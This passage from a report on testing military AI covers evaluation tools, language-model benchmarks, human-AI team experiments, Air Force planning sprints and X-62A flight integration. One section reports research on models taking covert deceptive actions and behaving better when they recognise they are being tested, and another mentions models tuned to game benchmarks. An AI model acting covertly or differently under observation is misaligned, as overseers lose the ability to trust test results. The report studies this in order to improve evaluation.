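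JATIC is a set of Python software libraries. Someone testing the vehicle detector could use one library to divide the data, others to look for label errors, damage the pictures and run attacks, and another to put the results in a report. Common formats for models, data and measures let the libraries work together. CDAO built the libraries partly because many of the department's testers knew little about AI, and it aimed to get such testers roughly 80 to 90% of the way to a solution. After the first prototypes, Kitware (2024) announced a second contract, worth $2.2 million, for its robustness and explanation tools.

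The Pentagon also buys AI systems that image tools do not cover. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) describes trials of a harness on models that process radio signals and on large language models. The Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence are seeking an evaluation system that would assess any AI system. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked industry for it in March 2026 under the name MYSTIC DEPOT.

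According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), the agencies want a harness that can run on classified and disconnected networks, attack models automatically and simulate poor communications. They also want it to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, which would take it well beyond algorithm testing. Suppliers still have to show that one product can do all of this.

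### What changes for language models

The question of whether a tile holds a vehicle has one correct answer, but a language model asked to summarise a report can give many acceptable ones. Testers can use multiple-choice questions, which are easy to mark but unlike most real use, or have people grade free answers, which is slow. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reality Check* that testers often use another language model as the judge. Most tests also consist of separate questions with a single reply to each, although users often hold long conversations.

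Testers also need to test the judge. If people consider 85% of the answers good, a judge that approves every answer will agree with them 85% of the time, so 90% agreement is only five percentage points better than approving everything. Testers should count separately how often the judge accepts bad answers and how often it rejects good ones, just as they count false alarms and missed vehicles.

Test data is much harder to keep separate from training data when the algorithm is a language model. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, which may include published test questions and their answers. Suppose that a model has seen 200 of 1,000 questions in training and answers 95% of those correctly, but only 60% of the rest. Its score is 67%, and the seven extra points come from having seen some of the questions. Outsiders often cannot check for copied questions because the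 developer has not disclosed the training data. They can instead write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and compare the model's scores on the old and new sets. This works only while the new questions stay secret, and if they are harder than the old ones, the drop in score will overstate how much the model gained from having seen the old ones.

Developers can also fit a model to a well-known test without copying any questions. Schwartz and colleagues say that heavy reliance on leaderboards, which publicly rank models by test score, leads to models that do well on the test at the expense of performance elsewhere. In the MYSTIC DEPOT request, the buyers ask suppliers for benchmarks with "gaming resistance", so they evidently expect the problem.

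Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, much as small changes in an image can change what a model detects. A tester can word each question in five ways and report both the average score and the share of questions that the model answers correctly every time. A hypothetical model might average 80% but answer only 62% of questions correctly in all five versions. The second figure matters more to a user who will ask once, in their own words, and cannot check the answer. Because the five answers to one question are not independent, 100 questions in five versions provide much less evidence than 500 separate questions.

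The test itself may contain errors. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) rechecked by hand 5,700 questions from a widely used multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of all the test's questions contained an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or an unclear question. In virology, 57% of the questions they analysed had errors. If every error were a wrong key, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 93.5%, and a model that scored 97% would have to be reproducing some of the mistakes. A difference of a point or two between strong models on such a test is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

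### Models that recognise a test

All the measurements described so far rely on the model behaving in the test as it would in use. But a language model can pick up signs that a situation is artificial and act differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). Schoen and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They then tested the models for covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task, using 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments that differed from the situations used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

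Some of this improvement may come from models recognising that they were being tested, so the rate of covert actions in real use could be higher than 0.4%. The models' written reasoning often mentioned the possibility of a test, and Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model recognises half of its tests as tests, and acts covertly in 0.1% of the tests it recognises and 0.9% of the rest. Testers would measure a rate of 0.5%, but the rate in real work that never resembles a test would be 0.9%. Running more of the same tests would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 0.9%.

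Testers can make scenarios more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real work. They can also compare results between cases where the model's reasoning mentions being tested and cases where it does not. This comparison misses any awareness that the model does not write down. It can also show only a correlation, since the scenarios that look most like tests may differ in other ways.

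An image detector has no written reasoning to inspect, but a simpler version of the problem can affect it. If all the test pictures come from one camera, the detector may depend on some peculiarity of that camera and perform worse with another.

### Choosing and rejecting models

Algorithm tests are especially good for comparing models, because every candidate can receive exactly the same inputs. Suppose that detector A finds 950 of 1,000 vehicles and detector B finds 930. If testers had used a different set of vehicles for each, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.1 to 4.1 percentage points, and B might be just as good. Now suppose that they used the same vehicles, of which 40 were found only by A and 20 only by B. The standard error of the difference is

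√(40 + 20 − (40 − 20)²/1,000) / 1,000, or about 0.77 percentage points

and the interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points. The vehicles that both detectors found or both missed no longer blur the comparison. A is better on pictures of this kind, with the same number of marked vehicles in each test.

Rejecting a poor model can take even less data. If the mission needs 90% recall and a candidate finds 80 of the first 100 vehicles, the confidence interval is about 72% to 88%, which is below the requirement. Testers can then reject the model without paying for a flight. They should fix the sample size and the rejection rule beforehand, because if they check after every picture and stop at the first bad run, they will reject some good models.

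Sometimes the government cannot run this stage, because a supplier delivers the model inside a finished product and gives no access to it. In that case, the Department of Defense guidebook recommends testing the whole product for faults typical of machine learning, such as large changes in output from small changes in input. A buyer avoids this problem by requiring access to the model and its data in the contract.

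Passing the test shows how a model handles inputs that testers chose. Schwartz and colleagues think the biggest weakness of benchmarks is that they leave out how people interpret and act on a model's output. In the invented example, the test cannot show how many of the 95 real alarms an analyst will still believe after dismissing several hundred false ones.

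## Testing people and the machine together

In January 2021 the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) held a workshop on operational testing of AI. According to the workshop report, *Should you Rely on That AI?*, participants thought the greatest challenge in developing AI and autonomous systems was neglect of the human element. Developers often didn't think about the operator until late, or saw people mainly as a limit on the machine's performance. Standard test methods also concentrated on the technology and reduced its users to a question of "usability", if they considered them at all.

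The report describes several attempts by DARPA to automate the planning of air operations. The programme that equips the Air Force's operations centres never adopted the tools. Anecdotal evidence suggests that a chief concern was that operators did not understand or trust the machine's plans. Testing the algorithm alone would not have revealed this, because operators can reject even a good plan.

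ARLIS wanted testers to find out whether a tool solves the right problem for its users, whether it makes their thinking easier or harder, and whether they use it appropriately. A demonstration can partly answer the first two questions, but judging appropriate use requires a test in which the machine is sometimes wrong and the testers know when.

### The 2024 framework

CDAO's 2024 framework for human-systems integration gives testers 13 concepts to examine, tied to how a person observes, decides and acts. For the invented vehicle detector, observing includes noticing an alarm and seeing enough of the picture to judge it. Deciding includes giving the alarm the right weight, and acting includes sending a confirmed vehicle's position to the right person in time. If an analyst reports a vehicle in an empty field, she may have misread the picture, trusted a false alarm or clicked on the wrong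 tile, and each of these faults needs a different fix.

The framework links each person's behaviour records, survey answers and interviews, because group averages can hide differences between people. For example, ten analysts might accept 98% of alarms and another ten 62%, for an average of 80%. If the first ten also report the most trust in the detector, trust may explain the difference. If they report the least, testers need another explanation, and they might learn from the interviews that those analysts had no time to check the alarms.

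The framework also calls for testing with typical users, not hand-picked crews. Analysts who helped design the screen already know what an alarm means and which mistakes to expect. In the example, the detector raises 999 false alarms per 100,000 tiles. A hand-picked crew that rejects 95% of them would pass on about 50 false reports, while ordinary analysts who reject 80% would pass on about 200.

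The DoD guidebook on developmental testing likewise lists "calibrated trust" among the things to test early. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) argue for involving users throughout a system's life in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*. They add that traditional methods for testing with people need adapting because AI systems require continued monitoring once in use.

### People alone, AI alone, and both

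The central experiment compares how people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI perform the same tasks. Comparing the third with the first shows whether the AI helps its users, and comparing it with the second shows whether the users improve on the AI.

For the detector, one group of analysts would search pictures unaided, and another would search the same pictures with the detector's alarms. Both groups should have the same time limit, because an analyst with unlimited time may find vehicles that she would miss in service. Testers would also score the alarms on their own, as if they were final reports.

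Testers can use fewer analysts by having each one work both with and without the detector. They then need two sets of pictures of similar difficulty, since an analyst will remember a lorry she has already found. They also need half the analysts to start with the detector and half without it, because if everybody works unaided first, some of the later improvement will come from practice.

Larger teams need to be tested in more combinations of people and AI. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review of the field, includes an experiment with four kinds of team: people only, two people with one AI, one person with two AIs, and AI only.

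The number of people matters more than the number of decisions. Ten analysts who each judge 100 alarms make 1,000 decisions, but decisions by the same analyst tend to resemble one another. If n people each make m decisions, the equivalent number of independent decisions is roughly

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. With ρ = 0.05, the ten analysts' 1,000 decisions are worth about 168 independent ones. Fifty analysts who judge 20 alarms each also make 1,000 decisions, but these are worth about 513. An experiment with one excellent crew can produce a mountain of data and still reveal little about the next crew.

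### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting the machine's wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting its right advice. As rates, they are

- over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice
- under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

In the invented example, 100 of 100,000 tiles hold vehicles, and the detector raises 95 true alarms and 999 false ones. An analyst accepts 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones, so her under-reliance and over-reliance are both 10%. She confirms 85.5 vehicles on average, which brings recall down from 95% to 85.5%. She also confirms about 100 false alarms, so precision is

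85.5 / (85.5 + 99.9), or about 46%

Precision was 8.7% before she checked the alarms. Her checking removes nine-tenths of the false alarms at the price of 9.5 real vehicles.

These rates cover only the alarms. The detector also misses five vehicles, and an analyst who relies on it to flag every vehicle will not look for them. Testers can measure this effect by including vehicles that the detector missed in pictures the analyst has to view anyway. If unaided analysts find 60% of those vehicles and analysts with the detector find 20%, the detector is making them less watchful.

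An analyst who accepts wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it, for example by taking the same shadow for a lorry when there was no alarm. Testers can check this by recording her own answer before showing her the advice, then recording her final answer. They can then count how often she abandons a right answer for wrong advice, and how often she keeps a wrong answer despite right advice. But committing to an answer before seeing the advice may make people think harder than they would in normal work. Comparing aided analysts with a separate unaided group avoids that problem, but it shows only the average effect of the advice, not which decisions it changed.

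The test should also have the same mix of right and wrong advice as is expected in use. An analyst who finds that half the alarms are real will probably treat them differently from one who finds that only one in ten is. Her rates also apply only to the version of the detector tested, because an update can change which alarms she should believe.

### Workload, trust and awareness

Reliance rates show what people did, and other measures, such as workload, help explain why. Testers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate six things, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They can also add a small second task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slower responses suggest the main task leaves less attention to spare.

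Testers shouldn't assume that AI reduces workload. ARLIS warns that workload often rises, because people have to supervise the machine, correct it and take on extra tasks they supposedly now have time for. At ten seconds per alarm, checking the hypothetical detector's 1,094 alarms would take just over three hours.

ARLIS defines trust as willingness to be vulnerable to the unpredicted actions of another entity, whereas trustworthiness depends on how reliable and predictable the system is. Trust is well calibrated when people rely on a system where it works and doubt it where it fails, so a high average score on a trust questionnaire doesn't show that trust is well calibrated. The detector finds 98% of vehicles in the open but 68% under trees, so testers would check whether analysts search wooded pictures more carefully themselves.

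Situation awareness means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. A common test is to freeze a simulation at an unexpected moment, blank the screens and ask questions with known answers, such as where the last three confirmed vehicles were heading. This measures knowledge more directly than asking people how aware they felt, but it interrupts the work, so testers need to do it sparingly.

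### Beating the better of the two

A team can do better than people alone and worse than the AI alone. For a simple case, take yes-or-no questions on which the AI is right with probability p. If people over-rely at rate o and under-rely at rate u, the team's accuracy is

p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o)

The team does better than the AI only if

(1 − p)(1 − o) > pu

People using an AI are right more often than the AI alone only if they catch more of its mistakes than they reject of its correct answers. For example, if an AI is right 900 times in 1,000, and users catch 40 of its 100 mistakes but reject 45 of its 900 right answers, together they are right 895 times. If the users would have scored 800 by themselves, the AI has helped them a great deal, but the combined score is still slightly lower than the AI's own.

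The more accurate an AI is, the better its users have to be at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. An AI with 99% accuracy makes ten mistakes in 1,000 answers. If users catch four of those mistakes but also reject four of the 990 right answers, overall accuracy does not improve.

The comparison also depends on how testers set up the AI-alone arrangement. The table uses an invented rule that gives ten penalty points for each missed vehicle and one for each false report. Under the table's assumptions, an analyst working alone finds 60 of the 100 vehicles and makes 40 false reports.

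| Arrangement | Vehicles found | False reports | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 60 | 40 | 440 |
| Detector alone, original threshold | 95 | 999 | 1,049 |
| Detector alone, stricter threshold | 85 | 100 | 250 |
| Analyst with detector, original threshold | 85.5 | 100 | 245 |

The analyst with the detector easily beats both the analyst alone and the detector alone at the same threshold. But the detector alone at the stricter threshold gives almost the same result without her three hours of checking. A fair test therefore compares the analyst and detector together with the detector alone at the setting that best suits the task. Here the analyst might make better use of her time by checking the 185 alarms that remain at the stricter threshold, or by looking for vehicles the detector missed.

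### Experiments that compared all three

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

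The results depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed people alone (g = 0.46). When the AI did better, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The formula above suggests one reason: when the AI is strong, users have few of its mistakes to correct and many right answers they could wrongly override. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference on average. A designer who adds either feature to the detector's screen should therefore test whether it helps.

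Combinations did worse on decisions, such as classifying a picture or forecasting a result, with g = −0.27. On tasks where people created something, such as a text, the estimate was positive at 0.19, but not clearly different from zero. Only about a tenth of the effect sizes came from such tasks, so the evidence on them is limited. The experiments also varied enormously and were published between 2020 and mid-2023, before most people had much practice with chatbots. The average of −0.23 is a good reason to include an AI-alone arrangement in a test, but it doesn't reliably predict how any particular team will perform.

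Two later medical trials used more capable language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either GPT-4 and their usual references or the references alone. On written cases, the typical doctor scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

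A different way of working together did better in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians and an AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. In the trial of 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, those who gave their own first 82%, and those with ordinary references 75%. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either joint result. So changing the procedure helped clinicians benefit from the AI, but the trial did not show that the two together did better than the AI alone.

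Both trials used written cases that already contained the relevant facts. That suits a language model but leaves out gathering the facts, which is a large part of a doctor's work. Someone who feels ill at home has to decide which facts to mention.

### Where the help is lost

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), at the University of Oxford, tested that situation in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do next, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever method they would normally use at home.

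When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right step in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

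Users often left out important details in their first message, so some accuracy was lost before the model had the facts. More was lost after the model had named the right condition among several possibilities. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, about twice as often as users gave one in their final answers. A developer could address the first loss by making the model ask more questions, and the second by making its final advice clearer. A developer who saw only the 94.9% would have thought neither change was necessary.

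In a proposal from the Maryland workshop, ARLIS suggested building simulated operators, or "digital twins", to explore a tool's usefulness when real operators are scarce, but said that simulation should never completely replace testing with operators. Bean and colleagues tried using a language model to play the patient and found that these simulated conversations did not predict the failures of real people. Simulated users may still be an easy way to expose obvious faults, but their success is weak evidence that people will succeed.

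The participants were acting out scenarios and were not ill, so trials with real patients are needed to show what people do when they are frightened or in pain. The models were also old by 2026, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing facts. But a higher score for a model alone would not show that people do better when they use it, because most of the loss in performance in this trial arose in the interaction between the model and its users.

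### A user trial as evidence about danger

Sometimes testers hope that people will gain little from an AI. Language models do well on written biology questions, so developers and governments worry that the models could help untrained people carry out dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this question. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a virology procedure. They were randomly assigned to work with language models or with the internet only, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

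There was no AI-alone arrangement, since a chatbot cannot handle a pipette. The important comparison was with the internet, because novices already have that.

Only four of the 77 people in the language-model group (5.2%) completed the main workflow, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −9 to +6 percentage points, so the trial could not rule out that language models nearly double the completion rate.

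Results for the separate tasks were a little less reassuring, because the language-model group had higher success rates in four of the five. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, although chance could explain the difference (P = 0.059). After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

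How to read these numbers depends on the decision. Someone choosing a teaching aid might conclude that the models are hardly worth paying for, but someone deciding whether to restrict a model must also consider the upper end of the range, because wrongly assuming the model is harmless could do far more harm than an unnecessary restriction. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make most novices competent virologists in a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence about later models or people who already have some training.

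### The Air Force's planning trials

The best-known recent military tests of this kind are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series, which began in 2025. In each sprint, companies spend about two weeks building AI tools for one part of battle management, which means directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. Military operators try the tools in simulated scenarios and tell the developers what to change.

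In the first sprint, crews worked with their existing tools and then tried prototype aids on a similar scenario, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment*. This order is a problem because the crews had already practised by the time they received the aids. In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an account by the Air Force's public affairs staff, Henley (2025) quoted the project's leader as saying that machine support can greatly reduce decision time and improve decisions.

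The second sprint, in July 2025, was about choosing the best weapon or other asset for a target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that one participant took about ten minutes to complete the process in a baseline run. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many, with error rates similar to people's.

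The published speeds are inconsistent. Sixteen times faster than ten minutes is about 38 seconds, but the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* gives less than ten seconds, which is more than 60 times faster. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that a general put the figure at about 400 times, and that not all the plans would work. These numbers may come from different tasks or measure different parts of the process, and they can't be combined without definitions.

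Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, which would take a person 50 minutes to read at ten seconds each. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, although Ohlund said a single fix would have raised this above 90%. The tools ranked their recommendations, so a useful test would measure how often the top few were valid and how often operators noticed the invalid ones.

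The third sprint, in September 2025, produced the most widely quoted result. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's own account. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part with six company teams and one military software team. The task was to produce courses of action, which are plans setting out a sequence of moves and the support they need. The best AI tool's plans were 97% "viable and tactically valid", while 48% of people's plans were valid. People took about 19 minutes, and the AI systems could produce plans in under a minute.

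These figures compare AI with people. Although the title mentions "human-machine teaming", the account gives no score for people working with the AI. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If so, the plan that matters is the one an officer produces after correcting the AI's draft, and the 97% figure does not describe that plan.

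The comparison is also uneven because it sets the best of several AI tools against people's overall result, and the top score probably includes some luck. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores or say how many plans it counted, so outsiders cannot calculate a confidence interval.

The Air Force judged the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Neither account identifies the judges, explains how they decided that a plan was valid, or reports whether they knew which plans came from a machine. The biology trial hid the source as a precaution, since judges who know it may be too kind to a new tool or too hard on it.

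In the same article, Ohlund gave several reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, gave them one hour and put them under stress. Participants also used unclassified imitations of the networks and data they were used to. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, yet the problems included investigating a strange electromagnetic signal.

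The AI tools had not seen the problems before either, and both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents. But the company behind the 97% result had put all the data into a common format, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software, so the winning "AI" included a good deal of human preparation. In an operation, somebody would have to repeat this work whenever the guidance or the list of available weapons changed, and that time should count when measuring the machine's speed.

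The result still has some value. Operators may well face unfamiliar problems under pressure in a war, and a tool that retains every page of a briefing could help them. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out. Henley reports that operators' trust in the AI rose during the sprint. Whether that was desirable depends on how well they could pick out the invalid plans. Testers could measure this by mixing known bad plans with good ones and counting how many of each the operators approved.

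In May 2026 the Air Force combined several tools in a two-week experiment called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). One tool recommended what to do about a target, another chose suitable forces and a third built the full plan. Operators used the tools to complete tasks, so the experiment was closer to a test of people and machines as a team. Captain Adam Sochia said that one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that they could now finish five or six with the tool. But his team had also practiced for a week by then, and the developers had changed the software.

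In *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Henley describes how the operators also served as evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them. This is excellent for finding faults quickly, but people who have spent two weeks improving a tool are no longer typical users and have some stake in its success. The account also mentions a remarkable increase in plan quality during the second week but gives no accuracy figures. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said analysis was continuing and the first trends showed faster decisions.

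Another DASH experiment in July 2026 collected data on operators' workload. According to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, the 711th Human Performance Wing, a military unit that studies how people work, did part of the analysis. Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that a well-designed human-machine team can free some of an operator's mental capacity. For the detector's analyst, the equivalent evidence would be her workload scores and the number of vehicles she found, with and without alarms.

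### The Pentagon's 2026 request

The MYSTIC DEPOT request of March 2026 would make the three-way comparison a standard part of testing. Peck's Military Times report quotes the request as requiring evaluation to show whether human-AI teams do better than "either humans or AI alone". The requested system must let human experts assess workload, usability and mission performance in all three arrangements. Testers must also be able to reproduce its simulated stress and network failures, so that each arrangement faces the same difficulties.

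The published results of the third DASH sprint could not meet this demand because they did not include a team score. The findings of Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that many teams that perform better than their users alone would not meet it either.

People sometimes need to stay involved even when they and the AI together do no better than the AI alone. Helmer and colleagues start from an international declaration that people must remain responsible for the use of military AI. Where a rule requires a human decision, the practical choice is between people with the AI and people without it. The AI-alone score still shows how much performance is lost when people reject good advice, and therefore how much a better screen or better training might recover. It can also mislead if it leaves out what the person contributes. For example, a score for finding vehicles does not measure whether the analyst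 recognises that one of them is an ambulance.

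## Testing the model inside the full system

In the invented example, the analyst and the detector together find 85.5% of the vehicles if every picture reaches her intact and on time. Systems-integration testing checks whether that happens. Engineers connect the model to the camera, radio link, computer and display, and testers check whether it still works.

Joining parts can cause faults that no part has alone. Suppose the drone sends its pictures to a computer on the ground, which runs the model and requests a sharper copy of every tile where the model raises an alarm. The radio link can carry 20 copies a minute. The model raises 11 alarms a minute in clear weather, but 25 in haze. The link then falls behind and compresses the pictures more heavily to catch up. The compressed pictures cause more false alarms, and each one brings another request. The model and the link could both have passed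 their own tests. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing calls such behaviour "intra-system emergence".

### The five activities

CDAO's 2024 framework for this stage has five core activities. The tests and limits in this table are invented ones for the vehicle detector.

| Activity | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Show the camera 1,000 marked vehicles and count the correct alarms on the display | At least 930, against 950 for the model alone |
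| Reliability | Run 59 four-hour missions in typical heat and dust | No mission stops early |
| Security | Send false pictures from a second transmitter | The ground computer rejects them all and warns the operator within five seconds |
| Compatibility | Run the same pictures on the office computer and the field computer | The field computer repeats at least 99% of the office computer's alarms and takes under two seconds per picture |
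| Interoperability | Send 500 confirmed positions to the map at headquarters | All 500 appear within ten metres of the right place, with the right time |

Functionality is the whole system's ability to do its intended work. CDAO defines reliability as the probability that the system performs a function under stated conditions for a stated time, so a reliability figure means little without both. If a system completes 59 missions without a failure, the formula for clean records gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%.

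Security testers look for weaknesses that an attacker could use. One poorly protected part can give access to the rest of the system. CDAO recommends automated searches for new weaknesses and a threat model, which sets out possible attacks and the failures each could cause. The guidebook warns that building and updating a threat model usually takes considerable money and expertise.

Compatibility means that the parts work properly side by side. The criterion in the table compares alarms rather than tiles, because a field computer that never raised an alarm would still match the office computer's results on 98.9% of tiles.

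Interoperability means that the parts exchange information correctly. For example, the detector might send a latitude of 34.30 degrees to mapping software that reads the digits after the point as minutes. The software would then place the vehicle at 34 degrees 30 minutes, about 22 kilometres from its real position, and neither program would report an error.

A model that has passed testing can fail after an update to any part of the system. According to the guidebook, new software or hardware elsewhere in the system may require developers to retrain the model, and they may have to train two cooperating models together.

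### Joining the parts one at a time

Each round of integration consists of preparation, execution and review. Preparation begins with a map of the connections. Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues (2024) describe such maps in *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD*, using the design of an autonomous ground vehicle to which they added an AI planner. The maps show which data enter and leave the AI and what range of outputs is acceptable. With these maps, testers can choose tests for each connection even when they cannot see inside the AI.

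Before adding a part, testers decide what they will measure and what counts as a pass. They also record the versions of the model, its training data and the other software. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a change in the results came from the new part or from an update to an old one.

During execution, the detector's testers might first feed recorded pictures straight into the field computer. Next they would send the same pictures over the radio link, then replace the recordings with a live camera, and finally switch on the requests for sharper copies. If the alarm rate in haze stays near 25 a minute through the first three steps and climbs at the fourth, they know to look for the cause in those requests.

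If engineers join five parts at once and something fails, any of the ten possible pairs could be responsible. If they add the fifth part to four that already work together, only four pairs are new. This doesn't always isolate the fault, which may involve three parts at once or may have gone undetected in earlier tests. Gradual integration also takes longer, because testers have to repeat earlier tests after each addition.

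In the review, testers compare the results with those of the previous step and decide whether to repair a connection, adjust the model or send it back for retraining. They also update the assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the system is fit for a stated use.

Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that the department may have no access to a developer's training data and may be unable to share its own sensitive data. This can make a fault hard to explain. If the detector's recall falls when engineers add the radio link, government testers may be unable to check whether the training data included compressed pictures, and the developer may be unable to see the pictures the model failed on.

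### The X-62A: from simulation to flight

The X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft, is a well-documented public example of step-by-step integration. Its AI pilots came from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. In August 2020, several of these AI pilots fought simulated dogfights (close-range air combat), and the winner beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

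In December 2022 four development teams flew their software in the real aircraft over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The opponents and weapons were still simulated, and a safety pilot aboard could take over. The programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. He also said the programme had skipped a planned phase with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. The safety pilot made skipping that phase easier to defend, but the first differences from simulation would then appear in a full-sized fighter.

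The X-62A faced live opponents last, flying against an F-16 with a human pilot in September 2023. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the gap in just over a second, so even a short delay between sensor, computer and controls would matter.

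DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Over those flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, they updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning. This is an excellent way to find and repair faults, but because the software kept changing, the flights don't count as repeated trials of one system.

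Kohler also reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Wallin, the researcher at the Center for a New American Security, described test pilots switching it off in response to unusual manoeuvres. Both accounts can be true, since Kohler's statement covers only the dogfights and Wallin may have meant earlier flights. Kohler does not report how many dogfights there were or who won them, so his account is better evidence about safe flight than about skill in combat.

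The next step was to add sensors. Defense News (2025) reported in December that the Air Force was giving the aircraft a new radar and other equipment for more complicated AI tests. In April 2026, with the radar not yet installed, testers mounted an infrared pod that finds aircraft by their heat. The AI pilot used the pod's live data to steer towards a T-38 jet. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights.

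Lockheed Martin, which supplied the pod and the AI, said the flights showed that its AI could turn sensor data into action "effectively and reliably". The published numbers do not establish reliability because they omit the number of attempts. Even with 27 successes in 27 independent attempts, the failure rate could be as high as about 10.5%, at 95% confidence, and several intercepts on one flight are not fully independent.

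A parallel programme in the same month added several technologies to the aircraft's computer at once. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* lists an AI pilot from an outside company, stronger rules to keep the aircraft within limits set by its users, and further work on computer chips. The teams completed all ground testing for both programmes within three months. Adding parts together saves time but makes faults harder to trace. This is easier to justify on a research aircraft with modular equipment and a safety pilot than on an uncrewed combat aircraft.

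### Small losses in a chain

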